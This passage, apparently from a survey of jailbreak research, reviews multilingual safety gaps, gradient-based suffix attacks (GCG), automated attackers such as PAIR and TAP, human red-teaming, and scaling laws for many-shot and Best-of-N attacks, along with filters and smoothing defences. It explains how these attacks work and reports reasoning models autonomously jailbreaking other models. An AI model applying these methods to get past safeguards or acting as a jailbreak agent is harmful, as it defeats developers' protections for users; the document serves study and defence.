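| o4-mini | hosted | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | hosted | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | hosted | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | hosted | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | hosted | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | open-weight | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | open-weight | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | open-weight | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open-weight | −0.1 |
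| Mistral Large 3 | open-weight | +8.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | open-weight, small | +0.7 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | open-weight, small | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | open-weight, small | +17.4 |

Only the gaps for Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 were statistically significant. The paper reports gaps of at most one point for every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points.

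The test may understate the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Its low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and Bengali has hundreds of millions of speakers. The team may also have combined plain requests with ones that carried a persona, as the original study did. The unsafe rates are much higher than those for plain requests in 2023, and the team collected twice as many responses as one pass through the test would produce. Deng and colleagues had found little difference between the two language groups once they attached a persona, so including persona requests would shrink the average gap.

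Results for African languages are much worse. In *LSR* (2026), a test of four West African languages, refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55%. But not every failure to refuse is a successful jailbreak. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages and found that they often neither refused nor helped, because their replies were too poor to be useful. As models improve in these languages, the same requests will start to get useful answers unless refusal training improves too.

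The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compared English with Korean, which MultiJail classes as a medium-resource language. Its 1,235 attack prompts covered subjects such as weapons, political violence and organised crime. To the researchers' surprise, harm scores across 14 models averaged about 10 points lower in Korean. One likely reason is that red-teamers had refined many of the prompts on American models, and some of those refinements stopped working in translation.

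The researchers then asked for the same help directly, without the jailbreak techniques. Hosted models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the five large open-weight models complied more often, by 6 points. The same five had mostly shown no gap in the MultiJail rerun, so the evidence on large open-weight models is mixed. Some of the caution in Korean was indiscriminate, since models also refused more harmless requests, in some cases about twice as many.

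Classifiers that anyone can download lag further behind. Azime and colleagues tested several, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, on about 1,000 prompts in each African language, half of them harmful. Nearly half the classifiers scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false positives. Random guessing would score about 50%. General-purpose chat models did better at the same task. The test did not include the classifiers that companies such as Anthropic run around their own models, so the language gap in those is still unknown.

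In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to a shortage of matched examples across languages. Most developers build and test their detectors in a few dominant languages. The team trained its own detector on about 3,500 harmless prompts and jailbreaks in 11 languages, aiming to recognise the intention behind a prompt in any language.

### Training on the missing forms

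Developers can respond to all these attacks by translating or re-encoding their safety examples and training the model on them, which often works. Deng and colleagues started with 50 English examples, about a third of them harmful requests with safe replies and the rest ordinary questions. They had ChatGPT translate the set into nine languages, then fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500 examples. Its unsafe rate on plain requests fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, but with the persona attached, the rate fell only from 80.9% to 60.0%. Translated examples fill gaps in coverage but do less against attacks that exploit competing objectives.

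Training worked even better against past-tense rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, then attacked it with requests it had not seen. Their results show that complete coverage has a drawback.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Attack success within 20 attempts | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
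| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The researchers think more data would improve this trade-off. Deng and colleagues similarly found that a larger share of safety examples made ChatGPT safer but less accurate on general questions.

New data has also improved classifiers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies, many of them on small or older models. One success in the review was SEALGuard, a filter trained on prompts in nine languages, mainly from Southeast Asia. Its rate of successful defence was 48% higher than Llama Guard's. Azime and colleagues trained small classifiers on local data in Africa, and these performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

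Careless translation can also do harm. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, performed worse after its developers added crudely translated examples. Local examples worked better, including some in Singlish, the city's mixture of English with other languages. Another study trained open-weight models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Some of those refusals were ambiguous, and until they were filtered out, the training raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points. Even harmless training, such as fine-tuning a model on a new language, sometimes weakens its refusals, which matters for anyone who adapts an open-weight model for local speakers.

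A developer can also translate the incoming text into English and classify the translation. One study in the review found that this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. It works only if the translator handles the language at least as well as the model does, which is a version of the requirement Wei and colleagues set out in 2023.

All these methods require someone to list the missing forms in advance. A few researchers are trying to avoid that by changing the model's internal workings. One method, from Lemofouet and colleagues, adjusts a small set of parameters so that harmful requests in a low-resource language produce internal signals like those that lead to refusal in English. It lowered attack success in tests on eight languages and had little effect on reasoning. The tests covered only natural languages and two families of open-weight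 models from 2024, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

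## July 2023 to 2026: programs, then AI models, take over the search for jailbreaks

Until mid-2023, people found almost every working chatbot jailbreak by trying different wordings. Programs had done badly at this because they can't change text in tiny steps. A program that attacks an image classifier can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the change helps, but one that attacks a chatbot has to search among separate words and word fragments, called tokens. Earlier in 2023, researchers had found that even the best search methods often failed against models with refusal training.

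### Search guided by a model's internals

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, largely solved this problem. Their program, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), adds a suffix, a string of tokens, to the end of a harmful request. It then repeatedly changes the suffix to make the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing, since the answer usually follows. Wei and colleagues had used the same trick by hand. GCG chooses its changes using gradients, which estimate how changing each token would affect the model's output. The estimates are rough, so the program tests a sample of the most promising changes and keeps the best one. The finished suffix looks largely like gibberish.

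Calculating gradients requires access to the model's parameters, so the search has to run on open-weight models. Zou and colleagues developed one suffix using 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna, a small open-weight chat model, and on 84% with Llama 2. An earlier program of similar design did equally well on Vicuna but worked on only 35% of the requests with Llama 2.

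More surprisingly, suffixes developed on open models also worked on closed ones. The table shows success rates across 388 requests for suffixes developed on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco.

| Target | Plain request | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
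| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The PaLM 2 figures are generous, since the researchers counted a success if any of eight answers was harmful.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the attack did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, making Vicuna a partial copy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on Claude Instant and PaLM 2. They suggest that models trained on similar text may share some of the same weaknesses. If so, keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection, since an attacker can develop the attack on a public model.

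The program still benefited from human help. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

### Perplexity filters and smoothing

Gibberish is easy to recognise, and defenders used this within two months. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter calculates the average

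−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter blocks the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value for any plain harmful request in Zou and colleagues' test set, so the filter reacted to strange text and ignored harmful meaning. A second version checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, which stops a long stretch of normal writing from hiding a short stretch of gibberish.

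Jain and colleagues tried the filter with five open-weight models. The simple version caught every GCG attack on four of them and missed 1% on the fifth, while the windowed version caught them all. But the simple version also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed version 9%. With one model, the windowed version blocked 16%. They considered these error rates too high to reject flagged prompts outright, and suggested sending the prompts to further checks or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

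Jain and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which used GCG to search for jailbreaks with low perplexity, but it was difficult to achieve both goals at once. The best variant succeeded on 52% of requests without the filter, and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. In image recognition, attackers had routinely beaten comparable detectors. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the computation needed to search through text, and they limited their attacker to the 513,000 model evaluations used in the original attack. A better search method or more evaluations could therefore weaken the defence.

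*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploited another weakness of GCG. The attack tunes its suffix so precisely that a few wrong characters ruin it, and replacing 10% of the suffix's characters at random cut the success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each incoming prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, a checker labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns one of the answers with the majority label.

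Suppose each altered copy independently defeats the attack with probability α. With N copies, the chance that the vote stops the attack is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 80%, ten copies stop the attack 99.4% of the time. But if α is only 30%, they stop it 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting makes the defence stronger against fragile attacks and weaker against robust ones.

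GCG's suffixes were fragile. SmoothLLM exploited this by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing characters in each, and following the majority of the model's responses. With more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. With two copies, it fell to 14% and 3%. A version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better, but the researchers had to develop it on an approximation of the defence because smoothing provides no gradients to follow.

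Each extra copy requires another full run of the model, and the errors make ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and errors in 5% of characters, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report a variant that avoided such a loss on a different test, which measured how well the model follows instructions.

Both defences depend on attacks looking strange or breaking easily. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search method that produced gibberish, but poorly against one that produced readable text. Such filters can also wrongly flag code, mathematics and web addresses, which can have high perplexity too. Researchers still use both defences to test new attacks, as in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026),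 but beating them is little evidence of an attack's strength if the attack is written in normal sentences.

### One model rewrites prompts for another

In October 2023, a week after SmoothLLM, largely the same group at the University of Pennsylvania published an automated attack called PAIR. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes how PAIR uses one language model to write readable jailbreak prompts against another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacking model uses the answer and the verdict to work out what to improve, then tries again. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones.

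PAIR needs no access to the target's parameters, so it can attack any hosted model directly. With at most 90 queries per request, it jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. Successful attacks on these models averaged 10 to 33 queries, depending on the model, while GCG used about 256,000 per request. PAIR rarely succeeded against models with stronger safety training, jailbreaking Llama 2 on 4% of requests, Claude Instant on 3% and Claude 2.1 on none.

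The researchers gave PAIR's attacking model three approaches to try, and role-play, already a familiar method, produced 82 of its 88 successes on Vicuna. PAIR's advantage was that it could write a new role-play for every request. Ten popular templates from JailbreakChat succeeded only 3% of the time on average against the same version of GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues point out that a filter could easily recognise the templates' distinctive wording.

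*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a method that improved on PAIR's search. PAIR follows one line of revisions at a time, and running many lines in parallel often produced nearly identical prompts. At each step, TAP writes several variations, discards those that have drifted from the original request, sends the rest, and continues from the most promising. The table compares the two methods on 50 requests. Query counts are averages per request and include failed attacks.

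| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 38 | 76% | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 40 | 90% | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47 | 84% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40 | 94% | 16 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11 | 96% | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55 | 60% | 116 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 60 | 4% | 66 |

Removing the variations lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo the most, from 84% to 48%. Removing the early discarding lowered it to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries.

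These rates are somewhat too high. The grader, GPT-4, wrongly counted 13% of failures as successes and missed no real successes. If those error rates hold for every target, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 falls only from 90% to about 89%, but PAIR's on Claude 3 Opus falls from 24% to about 13%. Some of the real successes were also mild. In one, GPT-4 Turbo answered a request about homemade explosives with an encyclopaedia-style account of traditional gunpowder.

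The defences that had stopped GCG did much less against readable prompts. In tests by Chao and colleagues, a perplexity filter on Vicuna cut GCG's success from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. Smoothing did better, cutting PAIR's rate to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. These figures overstate the defences' strength, because PAIR had developed its prompts against undefended models and could not adapt them to the defences. When Mehrotra and colleagues had TAP attack models while Llama Guard checked the answers, TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4 and 44% with Claude 3 Opus.

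By this time, GCG's suffixes rarely worked on GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues tried 50 on the June 2023 version and none succeeded, while Chao and colleagues measured a 4% success rate on a version from January 2024. Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so OpenAI may have made a fix, although the June version came out before the paper. Both later teams also used suffixes that GCG had developed for one request at a time on Vicuna alone, which probably transfer less well to other models. Results for GPT-3.5 conflict, with success rates of 8% on the June version and 57% on the November one.

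### Skilled people against the programs of 2024

By mid-2024, new defences had cut the success rate of automated attacks to nearly zero on standard tests. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether these defences would also stop people. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI, hired experienced red-teamers, nearly all of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. The red-teamers used a chat window to attack four defended models, including at least three versions of Llama 3. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request.

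On the three models with open defences, the people beat six automated attacks combined, including GCG and PAIR, by 20 to 65 percentage points. The combined attack counted as successful if any of the six worked. On the fourth model, whose defence was closed, the people succeeded on 70% of 240 requests. That model's developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, though under different test conditions. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

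The red-teamers also recovered biological knowledge that researchers had tried to remove from a model. Their success rate on the 43 test questions was 26 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined. This attack was harder than the others. The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, so the researchers dropped the 30-minute limit and gave the team 240 hours in total.

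These results show that a low success rate for automated attacks is poor evidence that a model is safe against human attackers. Human ingenuity may not be the only reason people did better, because each program had to succeed with a single message, whereas 92% of the people's successes on the main test took more than one turn. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison because the study can't separate the effect of conversation from that of human skill. They had wanted to include Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with harmless messages and gradually escalates, but its code was not yet public. The defended models also had no outside filters, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

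### Reasoning models that plan the conversation

A year later, AI models could conduct the conversation themselves. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private draft before replying, as attackers against nine target models. They gave each attacker a harmful goal and a written instruction to jailbreak the target, then left it to plan and conduct a ten-turn conversation. Unlike PAIR's targets, these targets saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up trust and escalate.

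The study, which Hagendorff and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, is best known for a success rate of 97%. This means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. Only about 2% to 8% of individual replies got that score, depending on the subject. The share is low partly because many replies came early in a conversation, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

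Results varied widely by attacker and by target. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to at least one attacker on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than about 4% of them.

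Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models makes it easier to break other models' safeguards. The evidence for a general trend is mixed. An attacker's success depends partly on its overall ability, but Qwen3 failed because it often revealed its plans to the target and sometimes dropped its role and began defending against the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped after a success and cited ethical constraints. In the earlier PAIR experiments, GPT-3.5 was a worse attacker than two open-weight models, and Chao and colleagues thought its safety training was one reason. Developers can therefore make a model less useful to attackers by training it to refuse to jailbreak other models, though this doesn't help with open-weight models that lack such training. In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues used a weaker model with less safety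 training to jailbreak stronger reasoning models.

Attackers can also be trained with reinforcement learning. PAIR and TAP start again with each request, and the attacking model's parameters never change. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets a reward whenever the target produces the chosen behaviour, so it can use what it learns from one request on the next. RL-JACK applied this method to jailbreaks in 2024, and *TRAP* (2026) combines it with a tree search. Peng and colleagues describe attackers trained this way that have only 1 billion parameters but jailbroke much larger models. Training one takes more machine-learning skill than writing an instruction for a reasoning model, but a model that small takes little compute to run.

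### Do people still have the advantage?

No published test from 2026 seems to compare expert red-teamers with automated attackers on the same current models under the same rules. But the conditions behind the 2024 result have changed, because automated testing now routinely includes attacks that use several turns. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models with single-message and multi-turn attacks and found weaknesses in all of them. *AJAR* (2026) describes a system that automatically runs existing multi-turn attacks, including Crescendo, and tests it on 200 harmful requests.

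People probably still have an advantage over programs against the best-defended systems. The reasoning models used as attackers in 2025 got almost no harmful output from Claude 4 Sonnet, while Davies's team at UK AISI had jailbroken every model it tested. But the strongest attackers now combine human expertise with programs. UK AISI's $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers, for example, was automated.

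The advantage in time and money is clearer. The table lists the time or money each method needed for one harmful request, though the methods were tested against different targets and had different success rates.

| Attacker | Skill | Access | Time or cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in conversation, 2024 | experienced red-teamer | chat window | 13–17 minutes per success |
| GCG, 2023 | running machine-learning code | a model's parameters and a data-centre graphics chip | 1.8 hours |
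| PAIR, 2023 | running a short program | paid access to hosted models | 34 seconds and $0.03 against Vicuna |
| TAP, 2023 | running a short program | paid access to hosted models | under $3 against the hosted models tested |
| Reasoning model, 2025 | writing an instruction | access to two chat models | one or more ten-turn conversations |

At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, 15 minutes of an expert's time costs $15, not counting failed attempts. TAP costs at most a fifth as much, and one person can run hundreds of copies at once. GCG looks expensive by comparison, but a suffix that works on many requests spreads the cost of the search across them. Developers can also run any of these programs on their own models before an attacker does.

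Automation has changed the price of jailbreaks much more than the methods. PAIR relied mainly on role-play. The reasoning models used flattery or friendliness in 85% of their messages and presented requests as education or research in 69%. The researchers had listed most of these tactics in the models' instructions and saw little creativity beyond them. FAR.AI's toolkit of building blocks also starts from known techniques. In *SoK*, Hong and colleagues had catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences by August 2026.

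Some newer systems look for their own methods. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an agent that builds up jailbreak strategies without starting from a list. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents were able to run their own experiments, and they designed search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones on open-weight models. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies the same approach to attacking AI agents that use tools. Its automated researcher's attacks succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 33% for the best existing search method.

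## 2024 to 2025: attack success rises predictably with examples, attempts and attacker skill

Once programs could make thousands of attempts cheaply, researchers began to measure how success grows with an attacker's effort. Success often rose along a simple curve, so they could forecast the result of a much larger attack from a small test.

### More examples in the prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern, just as it learns many harmless tasks from examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The attack became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000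 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues) tested the attack on models from several developers. Against Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The examples didn't have to match the subject of the final question, as long as they covered a wide range of other subjects. An attacker could therefore ask about a weapon without having sample answers about weapons.

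The attack's effectiveness followed a power law. In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power, so each doubling of the second multiplies the first by the same factor. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the graph is a straight line. For n examples, the researchers fitted

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful answer, averaged over many questions. It falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra examples lower it, and K is a floor that extra examples can't lower. The measure can fall as an attack gets closer to success, even while the model still refuses every time.

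The formula can also be used to measure defences. Anthropic's usual safety training raised C but did not lower α, so an attacker needed more examples, but each doubling of their number helped as much as before. Training the model on the attack itself, with up to ten examples per prompt, had the same effect. If K is zero and α is 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples. That may protect a model with a short context window, but not one whose window can hold several novels.

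Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a higher α, so they were easier to jailbreak this way. In-context learning on harmless tasks followed power laws too, which suggests that the attack relies on an ability developers want to keep.

Changing the prompt before the model read it was more effective. On one set of questions, putting warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Before publishing, Anthropic told other developers about the attack and put some defences in place.

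Anil and colleagues proposed using the curve to forecast how many examples an attack would need, but their main results show only how well it fitted existing data. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later found the same kind of power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, but *PANDAS* (2025) found that more examples did not always raise success rates on models of that size. *PANDAS* suggests that small models may use long prompts less effectively, or that safety training may have targeted attacks of a particular length.

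### More attempts at the same request

Best-of-N is a cruder attack that, unlike PAIR and TAP, doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones. It makes random changes to a request, such as odd capital letters or scrambled words, and sends new versions until one works. For images and speech, it varies features such as the font or background noise.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. The researchers manually checked every answer their automatic grader flagged.

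The successful prompts had little in common. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time. So blocking the exact prompts that worked would presumably do little to stop the attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. For images and speech, they predicted the rate at 7,200 attempts, with average errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models where the attack's final success rate was high.

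*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to averaging over requests of different difficulty. Easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so progress slows. If every attempt on every request had the same chance p of success, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts each would be (1 − p)^N, which shrinks much faster than a power law.

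Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When N is large, the share of requests still unanswered is then approximately

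Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α),

where α and β are the parameters of the distribution and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A low α means that many requests are very hard, so success grows slowly. (This α is unrelated to the one in the many-shot formula.) To make a forecast, the researchers estimate α from n attempts per request, then multiply the share still unanswered by (n/N)^α.

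The tests covered 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts that a request that failed all 100 attempts will always fail.

The ranking of attacks or defences can change with the number of attempts. In one comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for defences. One of them, SAGE, asks a model to judge a request before answering it. On a small Google model, SAGE stopped 99.8% of single attempts, but 12 of 100 harmful requests succeeded within 100 attempts.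 A separate classifier stopped fewer single attempts (95.6%) but let through 10 of the requests over the same number of attempts. SAGE judges and answers in the same reply, which varies randomly, so each new attempt is another chance for it to misjudge.

### Is it really a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that Best-of-N does not follow a fixed power law. In tests on small open-weight models, the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, so extrapolating from early attempts would have underestimated later success.

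Biroli's alternative uses five parameters for each model, and gives each request a basic level of difficulty and each random change an additional barrier. Fitted to at most 100 attempts, it predicted the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9, and a plain power law by factors of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the grader.

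Most of these tests added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which outsiders can't do to a hosted model. The main grader was also poor. On one model, people judged only 14% of the answers it flagged to be harmful, though the forecasts held up when Biroli used a stricter grader. The earlier studies give some support on leading models. Forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low where success was high, and nine of the 12 forecasts by Feng and colleagues were also too low. A power-law forecast from a small test will probably understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

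Other 2026 studies fit different curves. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding adversarial text to a prompt can change slow growth in attack success into exponential growth. Biroli thinks exponential growth may come from using too few test requests, because the curve eventually depends on the hardest request. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured effort in computation instead of attempts and fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The choice of curve may matter little for a forecast over one further factor of ten in effort, but it can matter a great deal over several.

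### From a small sample to a whole deployment

A developer with millions of users also needs to know whether any of those users' messages will get a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from the worst cases in a small sample.

They first measure each query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model gives the harmful answer to that query. A model may refuse a query in every ordinary test even though p is one in a million. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p. The method therefore ignores the average query and uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods. The researchers convert each p into a score,

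ψ = −log(−log p),

and take the ten highest. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. The points should lie close to a straight line, which they extend to much larger numbers of queries.

In effect, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10^(−8), and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10^(−4). The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^(−2) for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1), or one in ten, for 100,000. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries would have a serious weakness once users had sent it 100,000.

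Small risks can also add up across queries, as they do over repeated attempts at one request. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of getting at least one.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer to each query. Forecasts from 900 queries predicted the highest probability among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over a range of sample sizes, including samples of only 100, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time. Some misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed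 a bell curve.

A smaller test used full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted a reply as a success if it contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that future queries will resemble those in the sample, and the test attackers did not adapt to the model's replies, so it works better for a sudden increase in ordinary use than for a determined attacker. The team also did not test it on the billions of queries a popular model receives, because checking the answers would have cost too much.

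### The gap between attacker and target

Attack success depends on the attacker's skill as well as the number of attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairings in which one language model imitated a human red-teamer and attacked another. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

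The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and modelled success as a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(kδ + c))).

Here δ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and k and c are fitted to the data. Each time δ drops by a given amount, the odds of success shrink by the same factor. If each new generation of targets halves the odds, an attacker's success rate that starts at 80% falls to 67%, then 50%, 33% and 20%.

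Human red-teamers' ability stays roughly constant while models improve, so they may eventually fail to jailbreak a model that a more capable AI attacker could still break. A developer who relied on them would then think the model safer than it was. The risk to older systems also grows over time, because each new open-weight model can be a stronger attacker against the same target.

The forecast about people is less certain than the results for models, because an exam score is a poor measure of someone's skill at manipulating a chatbot and people can use AI models to help them. A target model's safety training also affects attack success, apart from its capability. Early Llama models did not fit the curve well, and PAIR had done far worse against Llama 2 than against the more capable GPT-4. Among attackers, the reasoning model Qwen3 also fit the curve poorly.

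Panfilov and colleagues' results are compatible with the many-shot study, in which larger models were easier to jailbreak, because the two attacks work differently. A persuasive attacker has to outwit the target, whereas many-shot jailbreaking uses the target's ability to learn from examples. Whether progress in AI makes models safer from jailbreaks therefore depends on the type of attack.

### A worked extrapolation

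Suppose a hypothetical attack is tried on 100 harmful requests. It has failed on 80% of them after 10 attempts per request, and on 64% after 100 attempts. If the failure rate follows a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 64/80, or 0.8, which gives an exponent of −log₁₀(0.8), or about 0.097. Two more tenfold increases, to 10,000 attempts, would reduce the failure rate to 64% × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%, so the attack would succeed on 59% of the requests.

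Hughes and colleagues' formula, fitted to the same two points, gives 66%. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve, if either, is right. A careful forecaster would take more measurements and leave the last few out of the fit to test the prediction.

Now suppose the developer adds a classifier that flags 10% of the attacker's attempts at random, and bans an account at its third flag. An account lasts 30 attempts on average, and has only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 100 attempts without being banned. The last column below assumes the attacker has one account for each request.

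| Maximum attempts per request | Success without bans | Success with bans |
|---|---|---|
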